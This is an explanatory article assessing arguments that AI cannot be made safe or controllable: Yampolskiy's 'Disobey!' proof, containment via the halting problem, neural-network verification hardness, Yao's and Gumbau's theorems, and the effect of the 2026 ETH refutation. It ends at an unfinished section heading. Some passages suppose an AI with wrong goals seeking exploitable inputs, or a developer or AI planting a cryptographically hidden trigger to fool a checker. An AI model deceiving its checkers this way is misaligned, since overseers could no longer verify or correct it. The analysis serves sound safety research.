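# How Arguments That AI Cannot Be Made Safe Are Checked, Accepted or Ignored

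## What arguments about impossible AI safety claim, and where they are judged

In AI safety, an impossibility argument is an argument that no method of a stated kind can make an AI system safe or remove a certain risk from it. Some are theorems in logic or computer science, proved from written assumptions, and many are essays. They usually concern alignment (making an AI system act as its designers or users intend), control (keeping the power to direct or stop it) or checking a system before release. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, which would do that work better than any person. If such an argument is correct, research funding and law should have different aims, but people who accept a wrong one could abandon work that would have succeeded.

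Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that a superintelligence cannot be made safe. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of one of his books, he says that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. He says engineers cannot find a safe design for a superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist".

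For that sentence to be true, "control" would need a fixed meaning, and control in that sense would have to be impossible for every possible design. The reason would have to apply to physical machines and not only to a mathematical model of them. Because Yampolskiy also holds that partial control would not be enough, he needs a further argument that anything short of complete control is too dangerous. The announcement's headline is a much weaker claim, that nobody has proved AI controllable. The Independent's headline, *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says*, replaced the lack of proof with a lack of evidence.

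### Three meanings of "impossible"

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) presents the academic version of the argument. Yampolskiy borrows a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had noticed that people say "impossible" both when they have a mathematical proof from specified axioms and when they mean "I can't see any way to do that". He added that he had only ever meant the second. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky uses a meaning between these two. He writes that building a friendly AI is not "truly impossible" but may be "humanly impossible", beyond what people can achieve in practice.

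Each meaning calls for different evidence. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line and then argue about its axioms. A claim of practical impossibility is a forecast about time, money and competence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes such a forecast. MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and no theorem would settle whether they are right. "I see no way to do it" describes one person's knowledge, and Davis, in *Impossibility*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, warns against treating it as more. A problem with no known solution may have one that everyone has overlooked, unlike a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out. Yampolskiy says that he aims to show impossibility in the mathematical sense, so it is fair to hold him to the strictest standard.

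### Validity, soundness and scope

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2009) recalls a valid but unsound argument from an early twentieth-century paper, though he had lost the reference. The paper used correct physics and reasonable figures for the energy in chemical fuel to argue that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The argument depended on an unstated assumption that the rocket's mass stays constant. In fact a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and chemical rockets have since put satellites into orbit.

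The scope of a result is the set of systems and situations it covers, and people often cite results beyond their scope. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a straightedge and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover a straightedge with two marks on it, which makes the task possible. Lipton advises that after a proof that no method of type X works, people should look harder at methods outside X. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) has a similarly limited scope. Its main theorem is that no algorithm can certify in advance that a system will still be safe after the next change it makes to itself. The theorem doesn't cover a single frozen version of the system, and the same article includes a result that such a version can be checked.

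A worst-case result shows that some instances of a problem are hard or unsolvable, not that typical ones are. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every such network, though many individual networks may be easy. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on this result and several like it, but notes that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The paper's claim is therefore narrower than its title. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and denies only that anyone can give a general guarantee across open-ended use. The worst case is the right test for a general guarantee, as Großmann says, because the guarantee has to hold in rare cases too. Worst-case results are of little use to someone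 who wants assurance about one limited system.

### From a model to a machine

A conditional result holds only if some unproved conjecture is true. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give an example that also shows how researchers build a theorem about AI. They ask whether a chatbot that cannot tell well-meaning users from ill-meaning ones could still give advice that helps only the well-meaning ones.

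They model a game between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains the other loses. A table of numbers $A$ records the defender's payoff for every pair of moves. If the defender chooses her moves with probabilities $p$ and the attacker chooses his with probabilities $q$, her expected payoff is $p^{\top}Aq$, and the most she can guarantee is $\max_p \min_q p^{\top}Aq$. Finding the strategy that achieves this is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time bounded by some power of the input's size. But in almost all such games, once the defender's best strategy is known, the attacker's can be found by solving a system of linear equations. That problem is in a class called DET, which is most likely easier than P.

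Suppose an AI's advice always lets the defender find her best strategy. If the attacker can read the same advice, compute anything she can, and also solve linear equations, then he can always find his best strategy too. An AI that does not know who is asking therefore cannot fully help the defender without also giving the attacker what he needs, even in a single game.

The condition is that DET and P differ, which researchers conjecture but nobody has proved. If the two classes coincide, the attacker could have found his strategy without advice. The properties would still conflict, but not because of the AI's advice.

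The theorem is about a game, and a theorem about a model applies to a real machine only if the machine meets the model's assumptions. Showing that it does takes facts about products, users and hardware. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They chose games of pure conflict because helpfulness and harm can be defined exactly there, not because most human dealings are like that. They gave their AI unlimited computing power, which no real system has. They also assumed that it cannot know who is asking, yet companies already release some frontier models first to vetted customers only, and a chatbot could ask follow-up questions that a sincere user would find easier to answer. An attacker might learn to fake the answers, but whether that would happen is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle.

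Theorems of this form are still useful because designers can learn from them which combination of properties to stop looking for. The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats every impossibility result as a design specification in this way. It follows the example of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can satisfy a certain short list of reasonable conditions at once. Economists came to use that theorem to help them choose which condition to relax.

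### Yampolskiy's uncontrollability argument

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops at once when a passenger says "Please stop the car!", even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by pulling over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger could use a workout.

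His proof against explicit control uses a single command, "Disobey!" The AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys, so it is out of control either way. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Against delegated control, he argues that a superintelligence acting on what some wiser, idealized humanity would want is no longer acting for the people who exist now. He gives no separate proof against implicit or aligned control, which he treats as compromises between the two extremes, each giving up some safety for some control.

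Yampolskiy sets out to prove that nobody can have both safety and control with 100% certainty. His alarming conclusion also depends on the premise that anything below 100% is insufficient when human extinction is at stake. That premise is a judgment about acceptable risk, and none of the mathematics is relevant to it. The result is also limited by his focus on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he chose on the ground that a solution there would also handle the easier cases. That may be true, but the easier cases may still have a solution even if the hardest one does not. Yampolskiy allows for this possibility, calling a tic-tac-toe program fully controllable and leaving the cases in between to future work.

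Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* reuses the "Disobey" paradox and defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. This definition is so strict that hardly anyone has complete control of even a dog. Haider's correspondingly mild recommendation is to give up on perfect containment and spend the resources on managing risk.

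### The survey of impossibility results

Some of the most useful criticism of the "Disobey!" proof comes from a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). The survey lists more than forty results from mathematics, economics, control theory and AI safety, and sorts them into five classes by what causes the impossibility. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that in nearly all of them, something of limited capacity has to capture something larger.

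| Class | The obstacle | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Formal proof cannot reach every truth | No procedure can verify all software (a relative of the halting problem) |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Behavior alone does not reveal whether someone has odd preferences or plans badly |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many theories | Nobody can predict precisely and consistently what a superhuman AI will do |
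| Trade-offs | Desirable properties exclude one another | Arrow's theorem on voting |
| Intractability | A solution exists but costs too much time or memory | Deriving ethics from the bottom up |

Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems are too specific to be very useful, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. They also graded the proofs, and list the claim that advanced AI cannot explain its decisions as unproven because the argument for it equates an explanation with a mathematical proof. They rate the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable as not fully rigorous, and mark its definition of "superhuman" as questionable. Results in this literature often depend heavily on definitions. Brcic's essay *Impossibility theorems in AI* describes a common pattern of proof that defines a superintelligence as strictly more intelligent than humans and derives a contradiction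 from that definition.

The survey's entry for the uncontrollability of AI reads "under degenerate conditions" because the proof covers only explicit control. The proof would hold equally for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for a person's control over himself. A sergeant cannot get a soldier to comply with the order "Disobey!" either, but armies still function. The definition of control is more likely at fault, and the survey calls for more work on it. More generally, the survey concludes that deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of safety but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and it leaves open how high a probability would be enough. It counts in the survey's favor that one of its two authors was limiting the reach of his own theorem.

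### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy's second argument does not depend on the "Disobey!" proof. He writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem is not unsolvable before investing in it, and that he could find no proof or even rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. The optimists he quotes offer opinions and estimates, such as Baumann's 80 to 90 percent chance of a narrow form of alignment.

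His critics reply that the lack of a proof that something is possible does not prove it impossible. Yudkowsky points out that "cannot" covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute the claim. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that people learn little about a problem's difficulty from early failures to solve it, unless those failures produce proofs of impossibility. He adds that such a proof would at least help people agree not to build the dangerous system.

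The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what to believe and the other about what to do. The lack of proof in either direction leaves open whether AI can be made safe. But a company must still either release a system or hold it back, so one side has to lose even when neither has proof. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* appeals to the precautionary principle, which requires developers to prove a new technology safe before they deploy it. A reader can accept that principle and still think safe AI is possible. However, "proof" in such a rule cannot mean certainty, because the rule would then forbid bridges as well as superintelligence if, as Brcic and Yampolskiy's reasoning implies, nobody can be certain about anything in the physical world.

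People debating online mix the two questions. In a comment exchange under *The Control Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant insists that the first powerful AI could make its own successor extremely robust. The other replies that one could just as well insist on dividing by zero, and adds, "The burden of proof is on you."

### Where the arguments are judged

Yampolskiy's argument has gone through most of the available venues, and each checks something different. A journal's referees are supposed to check whether a paper is correct and new. His journal received the article on 9 March 2022 and accepted it on 31 March. The dates don't show what the referees checked, but three weeks is short for a paper that draws on control theory, philosophy and several other fields. The survey was also published in a journal. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026),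 a new impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents, cites it from a 2023 issue of *ACM Computing Surveys*.

Moderators of preprint servers generally check that a submission is on topic and scholarly in form, but they do not referee its proofs, so the presence of Yampolskiy's paper on PhilArchive does not indicate whether its argument is correct. A version also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, with the examples of the car and the "Disobey!" order included. Forum readers can find a mistake within hours and explain it in public, but none of them is obliged to read the post. Government agencies tend to encounter these arguments when writing advice or rules, and they then consider what risk a product poses and what its users should do about it.

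AI companies test their own models against thresholds they set themselves, and a theorem about all possible systems has no obvious place in that procedure. The procedure also gives the companies a conflict of interest. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) report that OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk rating in its framework, in one of its models. They also cite a *Financial Times* report that the company had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. Bilge and Miotti write for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

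An argument that reaches any of these places may be accepted, rejected with reasons, or ignored. It is accepted when the people who rely on the result treat it as settled, as mathematicians treat Wantzel's. A critic who rejects an argument with reasons has to name the false premise, the gap or the overreach, as Brcic and Yampolskiy did with "Disobey!", and the author can then repair the argument or drop it. The same argument can fare differently in different places. A journal published the "Disobey!" proof as part of a case that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, while Brcic and Yampolskiy objected in their survey that the proof would hold for people just as well. When nobody replies, an outsider cannot tell whether readers found no fault in the argument or never read it. Yampolskiy reports a similar silence on the whole subject, having found no academic publication devoted to whether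 the control problem is solvable.

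## Proofs from computability and complexity: do they cover real systems?

Several impossibility arguments about AI start from theorems that computer scientists accept. The disagreement is about how far the theorems apply, since a theorem about all possible programs may not limit what people can find out about one program, or about the kinds of program they choose to build.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

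In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose such a procedure, $H$, existed. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes another program's code as input, runs $H$ to check whether that program halts when given its own code, and then does the opposite. It loops forever if $H$ outputs "halts" and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own code, $H$ is wrong about it either way, so $H$ cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no procedure can answer every case correctly in finite time.

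Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 by proving that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. To see why, suppose that a program $q$ has the property and that a program that never returns anything lacks it. To find out whether a program $M$ halts on input $w$, one could write a new program that first runs $M$ on $w$ and then behaves like $q$. The new program has the property if $M$ halts and lacks it if $M$ does not, so anyone who could always detect the property could also solve the halting problem. "Never produces a harmful output" is a semantic property. The theorem does not cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long.

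### A program that does harm only if another program stops

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues turned this into an argument about AI. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. They write $R$ for the superintelligence's program and $D$ for its input, the state of the world. A function Harm($R$, $D$) returns "true" if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans. A second function, Control($R$, $D$), blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if such a control strategy exists.

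To prove that nobody can write Harm, they describe a program called HaltHarm. Its input is any program $T$ together with an input $I$ for it, and it has two lines:

1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first line hurts nobody, because $T$ runs in isolation. The computer reaches the second line only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm is therefore safe exactly when $T$ never halts on $I$. Anyone who had a working Harm function could use it on HaltHarm to decide whether $T$ halts on $I$, for every $T$ and $I$. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the Harm function cannot exist.

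That much is valid, and it is Rice's theorem applied to harm. But the theorem concerns all programs, and a superintelligence would be one program. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that $R$ can simulate a universal machine, a machine that can run any program it receives, and that the possible inputs include every such program. They also assume that $R$'s language contains at least one explicit operation that harms humans. They changed the wording of their conclusion slightly between versions, calling containment impossible in principle in the preprint's abstract but writing "total containment" in the journal.

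The press reported the paper as a proof that safe superintelligence is impossible. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but points out that engineers only need to judge particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved far more complicated software correct, including an operating system. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

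An example from the original paper supports CSER here. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols among all programs of a given size that eventually stop. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state machines, using methods that worked on those machines but would not work on every machine.

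But the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs does not settle the argument, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and no procedure can decide for every input whether it will do harm. Studying a fixed system alone is not enough if it will run whatever anyone gives it. So CSER's case depends on its second point, that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER argues that the problems people care about are not arbitrary, and that a system that spent its time executing random programs would hardly count as superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people nevertheless choose what to compute for reasons, and that nobody would call them unpredictable in principle.

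The assumption looks more realistic now than it did in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run code. But an operator can limit how long that code may run. If $T$ is allowed to run for at most a million steps, a checker can run it in isolation for that many steps and see whether it stops. A larger limit may make the check too slow to be practical, but the question remains decidable.

The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires. It requires control to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A guard that blocked everything it could not prove harmless would fail this definition, because it would stop HaltHarm even in many cases where $T$ never halts. The proof does not rule out such a guard, which would be less useful but would still keep people safe.

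Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. They say formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a specification, already works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, but they doubt it could cover a machine with powerful sensors that works on epidemics or climate change. They also note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war, and say computability theory cannot settle whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. CSER grants that real AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

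### Systems that are safe by construction

Another way around Rice's theorem is to build only systems whose safety follows from their design, instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They show how to build an unlimited number of aligned systems using only a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it.

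Their main example is a filter. Suppose that a judge function $J(i,o)$ returns "true" when output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$, and that a model always halts. The system runs the model and releases its output if the judge returns "true". Otherwise, it releases a fallback already known to pass the judge for that input. Every output the system releases therefore passes the judge, whatever the model produces.

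The model has to halt because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. An ordinary feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. A chatbot could go on producing words forever, so developers set a maximum length. Running the chatbot in a loop as an agent removes the guarantee that it will halt. Melo and colleagues propose restoring it with a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

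The construction is correct, but in practice the main problem is defining the judge, $J$, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The fallback can also be hard to find, because doing nothing is not always safe. Yampolskiy gives the example of a self-driving car that stops in the middle of a highway when told to. And a judge that evaluates one output at a time could approve every step of a harmful plan.

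Halting also makes alignment decidable, but it doesn't make checking practical. A network with an $L$-bit input has $2^L$ possible inputs. At 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, there are already more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

### Hard to check in theory, checked in practice

Complexity theory deals with questions that a computer could answer in principle but perhaps not in any reasonable time. The standard example in AI is verifying a ReLU network, in which each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Verification means determining whether any input in a given range makes the network produce an output outside a given acceptable range.

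The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the solution is an input that makes the network misbehave, which can be checked by running the network. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method that worked on every network would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, which they write as P ≠ NP. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) includes a proof that the problem stays hard even for networks with one input and one output.

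*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) discusses a result in which adding random noise to a hard network's weights does not make the problem easy in general. So hardness does not depend on the weights having exactly the right values. This is some evidence against the objection that the hard networks are contrived and that real ones would never look like them.

Still, in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used their program, Reluplex, to verify properties of prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There were 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. One property was that a network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

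Each neuron is either on (it outputs its sum) or off (it outputs zero). Once a checker has fixed which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function, and linear problems are easy to solve. With 300 neurons there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex avoided most of them by checking a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately only when it had to.

Many current verifiers use a related method, branch and bound. They first compute a rough limit on what the network can output. If that limit is enough to prove the property, they stop. Otherwise they split the problem in two at one neuron, which tightens the limits for both halves, and try again. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) speeds this up by fixing several neurons at once and then searching backwards for the point where the property first becomes provable. The best verifiers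 now handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only to prove a narrow property, such as that no slight change to one particular picture will change its label.

Theory can also explain why some networks are easy to verify. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for two special types of network, including those with a single hidden layer, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, but exponentially with the number of inputs. The exponential growth is tolerable for a controller with five sensor readings, but it makes verification infeasible for a chatbot that reads whole documents.

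Verifying today's large language models is hard mainly for reasons other than NP-completeness. The models are several orders of magnitude larger than anything verifiers can handle, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text for a verifier to check.

### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses hardness results to reach a much stronger conclusion, that no AI can ever be a safety-critical system. Its central theorem is that checking whether an AI's policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a single input on which the policy does something unsafe.

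Yao's proof turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into a policy that reads $m$ bits, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input, and deciding whether that holds is a standard coNP-complete problem. This part of the argument is sound.

Engineers rarely require perfection, so Yao extends the theorem to systems that are allowed a small error rate. The extension holds for error rates below $2^{-m}$, because a formula that fails on one input has an error rate of at least $2^{-m}$. Yao then argues that high-stakes uses need an error rate of about $10^{-9}$, and that this "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. But the threshold $2^{-m}$ shrinks as $m$ grows, and at 30 bits it is already below $10^{-9}$, so the proof does not cover that error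 rate for systems of 30 bits or more. It does cover systems of 29 bits or fewer, but those have at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

For the larger systems, random testing can do what the theorem seems to rule out. Three billion random trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. This helps only if the trials resemble real use and the testers can recognize a failure. Yao is also right that one in a billion may not be good enough, since at that rate a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days.

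Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases are rare, and replies that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would search for unusual situations to exploit, so rare inputs would not stay rare. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the complexity theorem is about worst-case policies rather than inputs. It shows that some policies are hard to check, and a system's skill at finding dangerous inputs does not make its own policy one of them. Somebody would have to make the system hard to check, and Yao describes a way to do this with a hidden trigger protected by cryptography. The danger is real if the developer, or the AI itself, is trying to deceive the checker. Developers who want their system to pass can choose a design that is easy to verify.

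Another of Yao's theorems states that robustly safe networks have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of possible networks. Its proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push a safe network below the required safety margin. This is false for any network whose margin exceeds the requirement. As Yao notes, the margin changes continuously with the weights, so all sufficiently small changes leave such a network safe, and the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. Yao's own experiment also suggests that the volume is not zero, since 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

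The claim about safety-critical systems does not follow from any of these theorems. Yao reasons that safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of the ways a system can fail, and that AI is by definition used where no such list is possible, so no system can be both. By that definition, the collision-avoidance networks are not AI, even though they are neural networks with a safety-critical job. Yao also lists three possible ways forward, one of which is to limit AI to a level of capability at which verification remains feasible. That would not be an option if no AI system could be safety-critical.

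A sequel, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), starts from the fact that certain network architectures can approximate any continuous function, given enough neurons. It concludes that any useful network of this kind will fail catastrophically, because the functions its architecture can approximate include catastrophic ones. But a trained network computes only one function, and it isn't dangerous just because the same architecture could have computed a dangerous one.

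### Systems that change themselves and systems that people trust

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Gumbau, tries to rule out the solution that Melo and colleagues found. Gumbau argues that a system that rewrites itself, unlike a frozen one, might become any of infinitely many others, and that by a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds in all finite structures. Melo and colleagues do not need a guarantee that broad, because a filter that the system cannot alter keeps working however the model behind it changes, as long as each new version still halts.

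Gumbau's main claim is that no algorithm can certify a safe system's next version in advance. The theorem behind it is about a slightly different question, whether a program's status (safe or unsafe) stays the same after the change. Gumbau's own example shows that the difference matters. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and each self-modification deletes all of its answers except one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so a checker that knows the current version is safe can always predict "unsafe" and be right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the program was safe to begin with, and Rice had already proved that no algorithm can decide that.

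The claim is true for some kinds of self-modification. If a system runs an arbitrary program during each update and stays safe only if that program halts, no algorithm can always predict whether the system will stay safe. But this is HaltHarm applied to the update step, and it needs the same assumption that Alfonseca and colleagues had to add. Gumbau accepts that developers can avoid the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, which somewhat reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

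Gumbau also argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve the problem. A weak supervisor would see only a finite sample of behavior and could miss problems outside it, while a strong one would be just as hard to certify as the system it supervised. Gumbau treats the weak supervisor as a tester that sees only outputs, but a supervisor that reads the code can sometimes determine what a program will do on infinitely many inputs. Anyone can do this for CSER's example of a program that prints one sentence and stops.

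*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions of these terms, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". A trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

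Their proof uses a Gödel program, which is modeled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It takes as input a program $P$ and a record of the steps the AI took when asked whether $P$ always halts. If the record is genuine and ends in "yes", the Gödel program runs $P$ on that same input and returns something different from what $P$ returned. Otherwise it stops at once.

If the AI is accurate, the Gödel program always halts, because it runs $P$ only after the AI has correctly judged that $P$ halts. Anyone who trusts the AI can follow this proof. But the AI can never answer "yes" about the Gödel program. If it did, someone could run the Gödel program on its own code and the record of that answer, and its output would have to differ from itself. So people can solve a problem that the AI cannot.

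The theorem is correct under these definitions, but it depends heavily on how human-level reasoning is defined. A system that solved every problem it was ever set except this one would not qualify. The human advantage also depends on the unproved premise that the AI is accurate, and if that premise is false, the human proof fails. The system's failure is mild in safety terms, since it says "don't know" about a program built around itself. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether programs enter harmful states, and to systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. They acknowledge that their results are about worst cases, that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that the three qualities might be compatible under looser definitions.

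### What nobody can build

No tool can correctly determine whether every AI system is safe, and neither better hardware nor a more capable AI will change that. Any tool a regulator uses will therefore sometimes reject safe systems, miss dangerous ones or fail to give an answer, unless the regulator restricts what developers may submit. For example, the regulator could require developers to submit a proof of safety with each system. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the regulator's tool can be simple. However, some safe systems will fail this requirement because nobody can find a short enough proof for them.

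No one can give a complete guarantee for a system that accepts any task from any user and runs any code for any length of time. The assumption made by Alfonseca and colleagues is close to true for such a system, so Großmann's denial of a general guarantee across open-ended use is defensible. Developers can still guarantee specific properties, such as that the system stops after a fixed time or that nothing leaves it without passing through a filter.

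### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Undecidability theorems don't depend on unproved conjectures, but many results about how long a computation must take do. In October 2026, one of the most widely used of these conjectures turned out to be false.

3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. In a stronger version, SETH, which covers longer conditions, $c$ approaches 1 as the conditions get longer.

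OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm whose exponent grows like $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is eventually smaller than $cn$ for any fixed $c > 0$. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains the result and notes that the proof has a Lean version. Anthropic had independently found a refutation, and its *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model discovered the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler proof.

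None of this makes 3-SAT easy. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, the new exponent saves nothing at 65,536 variables and is still three quarters of $n$ at $2^{64}$ variables. The actual constants make this far worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Practical programs for problems like 3-SAT use a different technique, which derives a new condition from each dead end. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the new algorithm will never beat that technique.

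Theorists can now prove fewer problems to be slow. The safety-related result that depended most directly on ETH is about checking small ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used ETH to argue that simple enumeration is close to the best possible method when a network has many inputs. Better methods may now exist, though nobody has shown that they do. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) also relies on ETH and SETH, but it is about numerical calculation, not safety.

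The main impossibility theorems about AI did not assume ETH, but some descriptions of them claimed more than their assumptions allowed. Yao says the time needed to verify safety grows exponentially. If P ≠ NP, coNP-completeness rules out polynomial time, but many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Yao would have needed an assumption like ETH to claim exponential growth. Gumbau makes a similar slip with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Gumbau assumes that P ≠ PSPACE and concludes that some safety properties have no sub-exponential check, but the assumption only rules out a polynomial one.

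| Result | Unproved assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No general Harm function (Alfonseca and colleagues) | None | Unchanged |
| No accurate, trusted, human-level system (Panigrahy and Sharan) | None | Unchanged |
| No fast check that works on every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No fast check of perfect safety for every policy (Yao) | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No advice that helps only well-meaning users (Mattsson and colleagues) | DET ≠ P | Unchanged |
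| Enumeration is nearly the best way to check small ReLU networks | ETH | No longer supported |

P ≠ NP is a weaker claim than ETH, so it can still be true now that ETH is false. It also has better support than the narrower conjectures had. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note written two years earlier on why people believed that 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths had no substantially faster algorithms. Many people had tried and failed to find one, but only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to each. By contrast, a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Algorithms announced in October 2026 also refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths conjectures. P ≠ NP remains unproved, but the theorems of Alfonseca and colleagues and of Panigrahy and Sharan would hold even if it were false.

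## Unstated assumptions about data and definitions

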